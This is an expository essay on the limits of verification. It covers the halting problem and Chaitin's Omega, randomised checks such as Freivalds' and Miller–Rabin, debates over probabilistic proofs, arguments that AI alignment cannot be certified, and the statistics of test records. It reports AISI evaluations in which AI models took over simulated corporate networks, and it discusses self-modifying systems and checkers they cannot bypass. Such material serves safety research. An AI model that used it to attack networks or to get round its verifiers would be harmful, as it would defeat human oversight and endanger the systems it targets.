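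Anyone who knew the first *n* binary digits of Omega could decide which programs of up to *n* digits halt. They would run all programs side by side, add 2^(−|*p*|) to a total whenever a program *p* of |*p*| digits halted, and wait until the total reached the number formed by those *n* digits. A program of up to *n* digits that had not halted by then never would, because halting would add at least 2^(−*n*) and push the total above Omega. No algorithm can compute all the digits of Omega, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

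The digits are also random in the sense of having no short description. If a program much shorter than *n* digits could output the first *n* digits of Omega, a slightly longer program could use them to find the output of every halting program of up to *n* digits, and then print a string that is not among those outputs. But this longer program would still have fewer than *n* digits, so its output would have to be among them, which is a contradiction. The shortest program for the first *n* digits must therefore be about *n* digits long, although no chance process produced those digits.

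A formal system that proves only true statements can establish only finitely many digits of Omega. Chaitin showed that this number is at most the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems, plus a constant. Each remaining digit has a definite value, 0 or 1, but the system cannot prove which. Assigning a credence of 1/2 to each value is much like doing so for an uncomputed binary digit of pi, except that no amount of computing is guaranteed to determine the digit of Omega.

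### Whether coin tosses help

A program that tosses coins can do some things a deterministic program cannot, such as choosing a password nobody could predict. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed that such a program still cannot solve problems like the halting problem.

Suppose a program with a fair coin could answer every yes-or-no question in some class correctly with probability at least 2/3. A deterministic program could simulate its runs on all possible sequences of tosses, a few steps at a time. A run that answers after *k* tosses has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the deterministic program can add up the probabilities of the runs that answer yes and, separately, those that answer no. Once one total passes 1/2, that answer must be right, because wrong answers have a total probability of at most 1/3. The deterministic program can therefore answer every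 question that the coin-tossing program can, though perhaps far more slowly, since 50 tosses have about 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

This argument works only if the coin's chance of heads is computable, as 1/2 is. If a coin's chance of heads were exactly Omega, anyone could estimate the digits of Omega by tossing it often enough, and then use them to answer halting questions. A real coin's chance of heads may well be uncomputable, but nobody could tell that its digits were useful for answering any question.

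Coin tosses can help when many different answers are acceptable. With probability 1, a program that prints its tosses for ever will print a sequence that no deterministic program can. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) studied the task of finding any approximate solution to the halting problem. Randomised programs can succeed at some versions of this task with positive probability, but not at others.

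### Halting for most programs

Undecidability means that every procedure fails on some programs, but those programs could be rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe a procedure that decides halting for almost all Turing machines of one standard type. A Turing machine is a simplified computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. Its current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. In this type, the tape has a left edge and continues forever to the right. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

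A machine with *n* states has 2*n* instructions, with 4(*n* + 1) possibilities for each, so there are (4(*n* + 1))²ⁿ such machines. Suppose one is chosen uniformly at random. Half of the machines move left at the first step and fall off. The others behave like a random walk as long as they keep entering new states, because a new state's instruction is equally likely to be left or right. A random walk that starts at the edge eventually falls off with probability 1, and a machine with very many states will almost certainly do so before it returns to an earlier state. The procedure therefore only has to run each machine for *n* steps and check whether it has halted or fallen off. The share of machines it can decide approaches 100% as *n* grows.

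The argument fails if the tape has no left edge. For such tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee an answer only for machines with no instruction that leads to the halt state, which make up about 13.5% of all machines (the exact limit is 1/e²). In 2015 Bienvenu and colleagues still described the question for these tapes as open. The definition of a program matters just as much. If any text counted as a C++ program, almost every program would be trivial, because it would contain an error that prevented it from running.

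If programs are counted another way, no procedure can succeed for almost all of them. Bienvenu and colleagues consider optimal programming languages, which can reproduce the output of any program in another language with a program at most a fixed number of binary digits longer. In an optimal language, the number of halting programs of up to *n* digits takes about *n* digits to describe. If a procedure always gave an answer and was wrong about only one program in a thousand, its answers would narrow that number to within a thousandth of its possible range, which would shorten the description by about ten digits. The description can be shortened by only a fixed number of digits, so the error rate cannot approach zero as *n* grows.

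How often hard cases arise also depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, of which 1.6% were unsafe, meaning that they performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe program of any length. He then wrote programs to defeat eight particular checkers. Each program ran the checker on its own code and did the opposite of what the checker predicted. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was right about the programs written against it. Neither result gives the probability that a checker will fail on an AI system, because an AI system is not a random list of instructions and is usually not written to defeat a particular checker.

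### What limits the checking of AI systems

Recent arguments that nobody can certify an AI system as safe are based on three different obstacles: undecidability, intractability and finite evidence. Finite evidence is an obstacle because tests cover only some of the situations a system could meet, however much computing power the testers have.

Undecidability depends on unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not affect real computers. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so an analyst could in principle settle any question by listing the states. This is impractical because even one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. There is no general shortcut either. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within a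 time limit must, for some short programs, take roughly as long as the time limit itself.

Neural networks have a similar problem even when they perform only a fixed number of calculations. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If an analyst knows which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking ReLU networks against linear specifications is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but a fast method that always found one, or showed that none existed, would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe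 that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, however, and exact verification tools can check many smaller networks.

### Arbitrary systems and systems built to be provable

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what its designers intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, even if a program can judge perfectly whether each output is acceptable. Designers can still build aligned systems by starting from components they have proved to be aligned and combining them in ways that preserve the property, much as in the even counter example.

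Their simplest design runs the judging program on every output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. This works if the system always produces its output in finite time, so they recommend building systems that are certain to halt. The hard part is writing the judging program, and one that checks each output separately may miss harm that an agent does over many steps.

They also suggest that guaranteed halting would make alignment and other properties decidable. That holds if there are finitely many inputs, as in their example of a network with inputs of fixed length, but not in general. For any program M, there is a program that takes a number *k*, runs M for *k* steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether M halts.

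Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting systems to finite machines does not help enough. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but accepts that anyone with enough time can check a single fixed configuration. An engineer certifying one design for specified hardware doesn't need an algorithm that handles every specification and every machine.

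Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no guarantee can survive self-modification, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certified safety. His proof applies to update rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that can change itself only after a separate checker, which it cannot bypass, has verified a proof that the new version is safe never makes such an update, so his proof does not apply to it. That system can go on changing, but it would have to reject some safe improvements that nobody can prove safe. He regards restrictions of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, so the dispute is partly about how freely a system must be able to change to count as general.

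The same distinction applies to his claim that any supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself whether arbitrary code is safe, but a program that only checks finished proofs can be small and simple, even if a far more capable system wrote them.

### Behaviour in untested situations

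The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests cannot show a language model to be aligned, because countless possible models would behave identically in every tested situation and differently in others. This is correct about test results alone, and it applies equally to a pocket calculator, which might pass every test and still get an untested sum wrong. Engineers trust the calculator because they know how its circuits work. Developers can also inspect a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, but so far nobody can derive comparable guarantees from the weights of a large model.

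Agarwal combines the problems of finite evidence and intractability in a trilemma, arguing that a verification method can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system, a complete method certifies every aligned one, and a tractable method has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Faster methods that calculate rough bounds on a network's outputs are sound but fail to certify some safe networks. Scoring systems by test results is quick but can pass misaligned ones.

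Her argument from finite evidence uses a system that takes inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs for the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a verifier that tries only those nine inputs cannot tell them apart. A sound verifier must therefore reject both, which makes it incomplete because the system with threshold 0.04 is aligned.

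This proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only from its outputs. A verifier that can read the system's parameters would look up the threshold, and even one without that access could tell these two systems apart by trying 0.05. In more complicated systems the right input may be impossible to guess, and finite evidence is then an obstacle for customers and regulators who can only query the model, but not for a developer who analyses the weights. Agarwal claims that the obstacle would remain even if fast methods existed for NP-complete problems, but with such methods a developer could check a ReLU network against a linear specification exactly, without testing any inputs.

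The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks and linear specifications despite this objection, because NP-completeness alone rules out having all three properties if P ≠ NP. But it does not apply to every property of a network. For instance, a single calculation is enough to find out how a network responds to one particular input.

Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A method that bounds the network's output certified areas of up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for larger ones. The method uses the network's weights and was inconclusive because its bounds were too rough, so the result does not support her claim that it confirms the limit set by finite evidence. The 32 units divide the plane of inputs with at most 32 straight lines, which make at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so an ordinary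 computer could check the whole square exactly.

### Complex cases and degrees of assurance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that no fixed formal system can certify all of an AI system's safe actions once their descriptions are complex enough. The argument adapts another theorem of Chaitin's. Suppose a formal system that proves only true statements could prove, for arbitrarily large *n*, that some string *x* has a Kolmogorov complexity above *n*. A short program could then search through the proofs until it found one and print *x*. The program would contain only fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes few binary digits to write (20 for a million). For large enough *n*, *x* would therefore have a description shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts what the system proved.

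Hasan's theorem shows that the combined statement that *x* complies with the policy and has a complexity above *n* is unprovable. The second half is unprovable by itself, so the theorem does not show that compliance is unprovable. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h and *x* records a car's speed together with a million random digits of sensor data. The complexity of *x* is very high, but proving compliance only requires comparing the speed with 50. Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each action would be useless if complex actions could not have such proofs.

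Kang and Kim define a statement as assured when a formal derivation of it is available, so assurance has no degrees. Under this definition, a system that has passed a billion tests is no more assured of handling the next input correctly than one that has passed none. This does not show that the two records are equally good evidence. If assurance means justified confidence, it can come in degrees, and the size of a test record may matter, depending on how the testers chose the cases.

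Kang and Kim's definition allows proofs about probabilities. The 1-in-10,000 bound in the earlier comparison of two polynomials is assured in their sense, because anyone can derive it. But one matching test does not assure that the polynomials are the same, however small the bound is.

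## Algorithms that use random choices

Evaluating two polynomials at one random number cannot prove that they are the same, but the test can be repeated with new random numbers until it is extremely unlikely to have missed a difference. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds applied the same idea to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. His method checks the product of two matrices in far less time than it takes to multiply them.

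### Checking a matrix product

Let A and B be *n* × *n* matrices. Each entry of the product AB is a sum of *n* terms, formed by multiplying a row of A by a column of B entry by entry. There are *n*² entries, so the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that takes only about *n*² steps. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. One round of Freivalds' check has four steps.

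1. Toss a fair coin *n* times to get a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(B*r*).
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Reject C if the two lists differ, and accept it if they agree.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes *n*² multiplications, and a round does this three times, twice for A(B*r*) and once for C*r*, so it takes about 3*n*². For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then A(B*r*) is (41, 93) and C*r* is (41, 94), so the check rejects C. If *r* is (1, 0), both lists are (19, 43), so the check wrongly accepts C. The error is in the second column, so the check finds it exactly when the second coin gives a 1.

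With several errors, some might cancel out, but the probability of a miss is still at most 1/2. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if every entry of D*r* is 0. Entry *i* of D*r* equals *d* × *r*ⱼ + *s*, where *s* depends only on the other coins. Suppose coin *j* is tossed last, when *s* is already fixed. The two possible results give *s* and *s* + *d*. These differ, so at most one of them is 0.

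A correct C passes every round, so a single rejection proves that C is wrong. If the tosses are independent, the probability that a wrong C passes all 30 rounds is at most (1/2)³⁰, or 1 in 1,073,741,824. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 30 rounds take about 9 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

Some algorithms can be wrong whether they answer yes or no, so no single answer is conclusive. Running such an algorithm many times and taking the majority answer can reduce the chance of error. If each run is right with probability at least 2/3, the majority of *m* independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−*m*/18), so 375 runs are enough to bring the error below one in a billion. Repetition helps only if each run makes fresh random choices.

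### Testing whether a number is prime

Encryption software needs prime numbers with hundreds of digits, and it usually finds them by drawing random odd numbers and testing each one. The standard test comes from work by Gary Miller in 1976 and Michael Rabin in 1980. To test an odd number *n*, the software writes *n* − 1 as 2ˢ × *d*, with *d* odd, and picks a random whole number *a*, called the base, between 1 and *n* − 1. It then calculates *a*ᵈ and squares it *s* − 1 times, keeping only the remainder on division by *n* at each step. The number *n* passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is *n* − 1. Otherwise *n* is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, and the base is called a witness.

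Every prime passes the test. Fermat's little theorem states that if *n* is prime, *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by *n*, so squaring the last remainder once more would give 1. If the square of a remainder *x* leaves the remainder 1, then *n* divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). A prime can divide a product only if it divides one of the factors, so *x* must be 1 or *n* − 1. The remainders for a prime therefore either start at 1 or reach *n* − 1 just before they reach 1.

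For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. Since 560 = 2⁴ × 35, the test with base 2 starts from 2³⁵ and squares repeatedly, giving the remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1. The square of 67 leaves the remainder 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite. Fermat's theorem alone would not have shown this with base 2, because 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves the remainder 1.

Some composites pass with some bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes with base 2 because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2,047. Rabin proved that any given odd composite passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. The probability that it passes *k* rounds with bases chosen independently at random is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a billion for 15 rounds.

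This bound holds for every odd composite, including one that an opponent has chosen to fool the test. The opponent can know the algorithm in full, but must choose the number before the algorithm draws its bases, and at least three quarters of the bases will expose it. A program that always used base 2 would accept 2,047 every time. As with the comparison of polynomials, bases that the opponent can predict are no safer. (If the randomness lies in the choice of test cases instead, an opponent who picks the inputs can defeat the guarantee.)

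### How likely a number that passed is to be composite

The value 4⁻ᵏ bounds the probability that a composite number passes the test. The probability that a number that passes is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers people test. The two are easy to confuse, and Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, describes 4⁻ᵏ as a bound on the second, the probability that the algorithm is mistaken when it declares a number prime.

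About 1 in 355 odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime, so a program that draws 355,000 of them at random can expect about 1,000 primes and 354,000 composites. All the primes pass every round of testing. Up to a quarter of the composites, or 88,500, may also pass the first round, in which case 98.9% of the numbers that passed would be composite. After five rounds, up to 346 composites may remain, or about 26% of the numbers that passed, even though the chance that a given composite passes all five is at most 4⁻⁵, or about 0.1%. After ten rounds, composites make up at most about 1 in 3,000 of the numbers that passed, while a given composite's chance of passing is at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

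These figures assume that every composite is as hard to detect as Rabin's theorem allows. Most large composites fail the test with nearly every base, so the true shares are much smaller, but proving this requires another theorem about typical composites.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given an observed effect. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, states the general result that a number that passes *k* rounds is composite with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ times the prior odds against its being prime. Odds of 354 to 1 add only about four rounds to the number needed to reach any target probability. But if the numbers come from somebody who sends only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds it has passed. The bound of 4⁻ᵏ still holds in that case, because very few of the numbers will pass.

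When a candidate is chosen at random, the odds that it is prime before the test come from the random draw. When a mathematician asks whether one particular number is prime, there is no draw, and the odds express how strongly the mathematician believes it is prime. Two people who start with different beliefs can accept the same bound and test result and still end with different probabilities.

### Doing without randomness

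In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a primality test, known as AKS, that makes no random choices and never errs. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits in *n*. Dividing *n* by every number up to its square root also gives a certain answer, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of digits. In practice AKS is much slower than Miller–Rabin, so encryption software still uses random bases.

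In 1997, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson gave a reason to expect that randomness is never essential for answering yes-or-no questions in polynomial time. They assumed that some problem solvable in exponential time is so hard that even circuits designed separately for each input length would need exponentially many components. They used such a problem to build a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into bits that can replace the coin tosses of any polynomial-time algorithm with almost no effect on its probability of answering yes. For an input of length *n*, a seed of 3 log₂ *n* bits, for instance, has only *n*³ possible values, so a deterministic program can run the algorithm with every one and take the majority answer. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

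Even if the assumption is true, a deterministic version may be too slow to be useful. Freivalds' check needs *n* coin tosses per round, and *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) calls reducing or eliminating them a key research goal. According to *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018), about log₂ *n* tosses are enough if the list *r* is constructed more cleverly. That leaves roughly *n* possible lists, but trying them all, at about *n*² steps each, would take about *n*³ steps in total, as many as the schoolbook multiplication the check was meant to avoid.

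The difficulty comes from errors that cancel out. A single error has nothing to cancel it, so a list *r* of all ones always reveals it. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) gives a deterministic method that corrects a product with at most one wrong entry in about *n*² steps.

### Estimating a volume

Estimating the volume of a convex body in *n* dimensions is a well-known problem that is provably feasible with random choices but impossible without them, if the algorithm can learn about the body only through membership queries. A body is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as a ball or a cube does, and a membership query checks whether a particular point is inside the body. In the 1980s Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved that no deterministic algorithm using polynomially many queries can guarantee an estimate even to within a factor that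 grows exponentially with *n*.

A simpler argument by György Elekes gives a weaker result but shows the reason. Suppose every query inside a ball of radius 1 gets the answer yes, and every other query gets no. The body could be the whole ball or the smallest convex body that contains all the queried points in the ball, since both would give these answers. The line from the centre of the ball to each of these points is the diameter of a smaller ball, and together the smaller balls cover the smallest convex body. Each has a radius of at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 2⁻ⁿ times that of the large ball.

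In 100 dimensions, a billion queries therefore cannot distinguish the whole ball from a body with less than one part in 10²¹ of its volume, so any estimate must be wrong by a factor of more than ten billion for one of the two. This argument applies to deterministic algorithms because an opponent can work out all the queries beforehand and construct the small body around them. If the algorithm chooses its queries at random, the opponent has to fix the body without knowing them.

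In 1989, Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan published a randomised algorithm for estimating the volume of any convex body. Its estimate falls within a chosen margin, such as 1%, with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants, and it needs only polynomially many steps. The simpler method of picking random points in a surrounding cube and counting how many fall inside the body fails in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a ball fills only about 2 parts in 10⁷⁰ of the smallest cube around it, so even a huge random sample would almost certainly miss it.

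Their algorithm instead works in stages. Suppose the body contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside a ball of radius 10 with the same centre. The algorithm starts with the small ball, whose volume is known, then considers the parts of the body inside successively larger balls. If each radius is 2^(1/100) times the previous one, the volume at most doubles at each stage, and 333 stages reach the whole body. At each stage, the algorithm picks random points in the larger part and counts the proportion that fall in the smaller part, which is at least about half. Dividing the small ball's volume by the product of these proportions gives an estimate of the body's volume.

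Picking the points is the hard part. The algorithm takes a random walk inside the body, rejecting any step that would leave it, until the walk's position is almost uniformly distributed. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan proved that this happens after polynomially many steps.

This is consistent with Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem, which is about problems where the algorithm receives the whole input. Elekes' argument no longer applies if the algorithm receives a list of inequalities that define the body, because it can read the list instead of guessing which points to test.

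### Whether a probabilistic proof gives knowledge

A number that passes 100 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test with randomly chosen bases is prime beyond reasonable doubt, unless the tester already had strong reason to think it composite. Mathematicians do not count this as a proof. Fallis (2002) notes in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* that they are happy to use such numbers for encryption, but a number can join the list of the largest known primes only if someone has proved deductively that it is prime.

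Rabin's test was still new when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, questioned how much certainty ordinary proofs provide. They described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who had proved contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but nobody could find the mistake in either, and opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third group's proof agreed with the American one. De Millo and his colleagues thought that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing it, restating it, generalising it and using it elsewhere. They also reported the more radical view that, since a very long proof is only probably correct, mathematicians might as well state theorems with probabilities, as Rabin's test allows.

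De Millo and colleagues were mainly criticizing attempts to prove programs correct. They concluded that program verification was bound to fail because the proofs were so long and tedious that nobody would read them. Rabin's theorem meets their standard, since mathematicians have read and taught the proof that at most a quarter of bases let a composite pass. A particular run of the test does not, because nobody would read through the remainders it produces.

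Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* later that year that their paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. He objected that they had presented a choice between sensible engineering without verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters. Proof-checking programs have since weakened the argument that a proof needs human readers, although researchers have found errors in these programs too.

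The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason (one concerning truth and knowledge) to accept deductive proofs but reject probabilistic ones. For each possible reason, he looked for an accepted deductive proof that the same reason would rule out. In a mailing-list message, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he suggested that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results confirmed by probabilistic proofs.

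Certainty does not explain why mathematicians accept deductive proofs but not probabilistic tests, because a supposed proof can be wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the error. Reliability does not explain the preference either. To prove that a 100-digit number is prime by trial division, a computer might have to carry out up to 10⁵⁰ divisions, any of which could go wrong, whereas 30 rounds of Miller–Rabin take about 15,000 multiplications. Fallis concludes that the probabilistic test can be more reliable, even after allowing for an unlucky choice of bases. AKS, a deterministic test, may be more reliable still, but mathematicians would accept a trial division as a proof regardless. The understanding that proofs provide cannot be the reason either, because a long list of divisions that leave remainders explains very little.

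He does find one clear difference. A deductive proof without mistakes guarantees its conclusion, while someone can carry out Miller–Rabin perfectly and still get the wrong answer through bad luck. But he sees no reason why mathematicians should care more about avoiding bad luck than about the total probability of error.

Easwaran grants all these points for the sake of argument and looks for the difference in what readers can check. He calls a proof transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps. Suppose an author publishes 100 bases and shows that a number passes with each. Only the author knows that the bases were random. An enormous number of bases may let a large composite pass, and a dishonest author could list 100 of them. A reader who cannot rule this out cannot apply the bound of 4⁻¹⁰⁰ to the published list, because the bound holds only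 for bases chosen independently of the number.

An agreed public list of bases, such as successive blocks of digits of pi, would stop an author from choosing bases to suit the number. But an author who needs only some prime from a large set could search the set for a composite that passes the test with the listed bases. Easwaran therefore thinks that the reader always has to trust the author. He uses transferability to explain what mathematicians do, but leaves open whether they should insist on it, since experimental scientists rely instead on results that others can reproduce.

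In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) replies that readers can reproduce the test. An author can write that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, and readers can verify this by running Miller–Rabin until they are satisfied. The bases that the author used play no part in the argument. Readers of ordinary proofs also fill gaps in their own ways. Some will check that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying and others by comparing decimals, yet nobody objects that they have read different proofs. Jackson adds that requiring readers to be convinced by thought alone, without random trials, assumes from the start that deductive reasoning is superior.

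Easwaran had anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that readers can run the test themselves, but says that this gives them new evidence, as when a laboratory repeats an experiment, rather than the author's proof. Jackson is right that no reader has to trust the author, but readers who want that independence must each run the test again with a trusted source of randomness, whereas anyone can check a written proof at any time. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis acknowledged that his earlier work had considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians, though he remained critical of Easwaran's proposal.

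Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short deductive proof that it is prime, although the proof may be hard to find. An author can use random choices to search for such a proof and then publish only the proof, which readers can check without knowing how the author found it.

Hamami defends mathematicians on different grounds, by comparing a probabilistic proof to a lottery ticket. Most philosophers think that you do not know your ticket will lose before the draw, however small its chance of winning. If a run of Miller–Rabin could give you knowledge that *n* is prime, you could deduce that no base is a witness against *n*, including the next one you draw. But your only evidence is that a sample of bases contained no witnesses. Hamami compares this to drawing from an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three quarters are black. After drawing many white balls,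 you can be very confident that the next will be white, but he thinks you still do not know it.

One objection is that the result of Miller–Rabin depends strongly on whether the number is prime, whereas a lottery ticket carries no information about the draw. Hamami accepts that this gives the test an advantage over the ticket, but replies that the person running it still has no sign of whether this was one of the rare unlucky runs. An unlucky run would need no special explanation, since everyone knew beforehand that it could happen, while a false result from a deductive proof means that somebody made a mistake.

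The argument depends on the common judgement about lotteries, which stays the same however small the probability. It implies that someone whose test had an error probability far below that of a computer fault would still lack knowledge. Hamami limits the conclusion to knowledge and accepts that a probabilistic proof can justify belief, which is all a bank needs to generate an encryption key.

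## What a record of tests can show

The Miller–Rabin test works on every composite number because Rabin proved that at least three quarters of the bases expose it. Nobody has such a theorem for a car's braking software or a language model. A fault there may cause a failure in half of all cases or in one in a trillion, and testers have to estimate the rate from a sample.

The probability in a statistical guarantee comes from how testers choose the sample. If they draw cases at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations the system meets in real use, they can bound how often the system will fail in use. The bound covers only that distribution, so it doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker picks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that testing provides no formal guarantees and statistical verification provides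 only probabilistic ones. The same thousand tests could count as either, depending on whether someone drew them at random from a known distribution or wrote them by hand.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails each case with probability *p*, independently of the others. It passes *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

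(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the original right-hand side is 0.01, whose logarithm is −4.605, so the bound is about 4.6/*n*. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the tester can report a failure rate of at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, or at most 0.46% at 99%.

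The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect system would pass all 1,000 cases, but a system that fails once in 10,000 cases would also pass them all about nine times out of ten. Telling the two apart takes far more testing, because the bound is inversely proportional to the number of cases.Lowering it below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure, and lowering it below 1 in a million takes three million.

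A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a failure rate of at most 1% takes 473 cases instead of 299. The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance and report every series. Someone who runs 20 series of 299 cases on a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 64% chance of getting at least one series with no failures to report.

### Intervals for a success rate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated computer networks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability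 advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact interval for such counts in 1934. For 3 successes in 10, the upper end is about 65%, the success rate at which the probability of 3 or fewer successes is 2.5%. The lower end is about 7%, the rate at which the probability of 3 or more is 2.5%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often, because the number of successes can only be a whole number.

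The two intervals overlap a great deal, but this does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in 9 of their 20 runs combined. Splitting those 20 results at random into two groups of ten would produce a difference of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The two results alone therefore do not establish that the newer version is better at this test. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. It has some other evidence of improvement, since the newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did.

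All these figures apply only to further runs on the same networks under the same conditions. A thousand more such runs would narrow the interval but would not show what happens under different conditions. AISI points out that its networks have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off security alerts, so it cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

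Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a success rate *r* in *n* cases, the 95% interval is *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). If a model succeeds in all ten runs, this gives 100% plus or minus zero, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 69% to 100%. A model with a true success rate of 95% succeeds in all ten runs about 60% of the time, and each time the simple formula's interval excludes the true rate. Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argued in 2025 against using the formula for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is a more recent comparison of the alternatives.

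### Hoeffding's inequality

Some tests produce a score instead of a pass or a fail, such as the share of a task's steps that a model completes. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that applies to any such score between 0 and 1. If the *n* scores are independent, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by *t* or more is at most

2e^(−2*nt*²)

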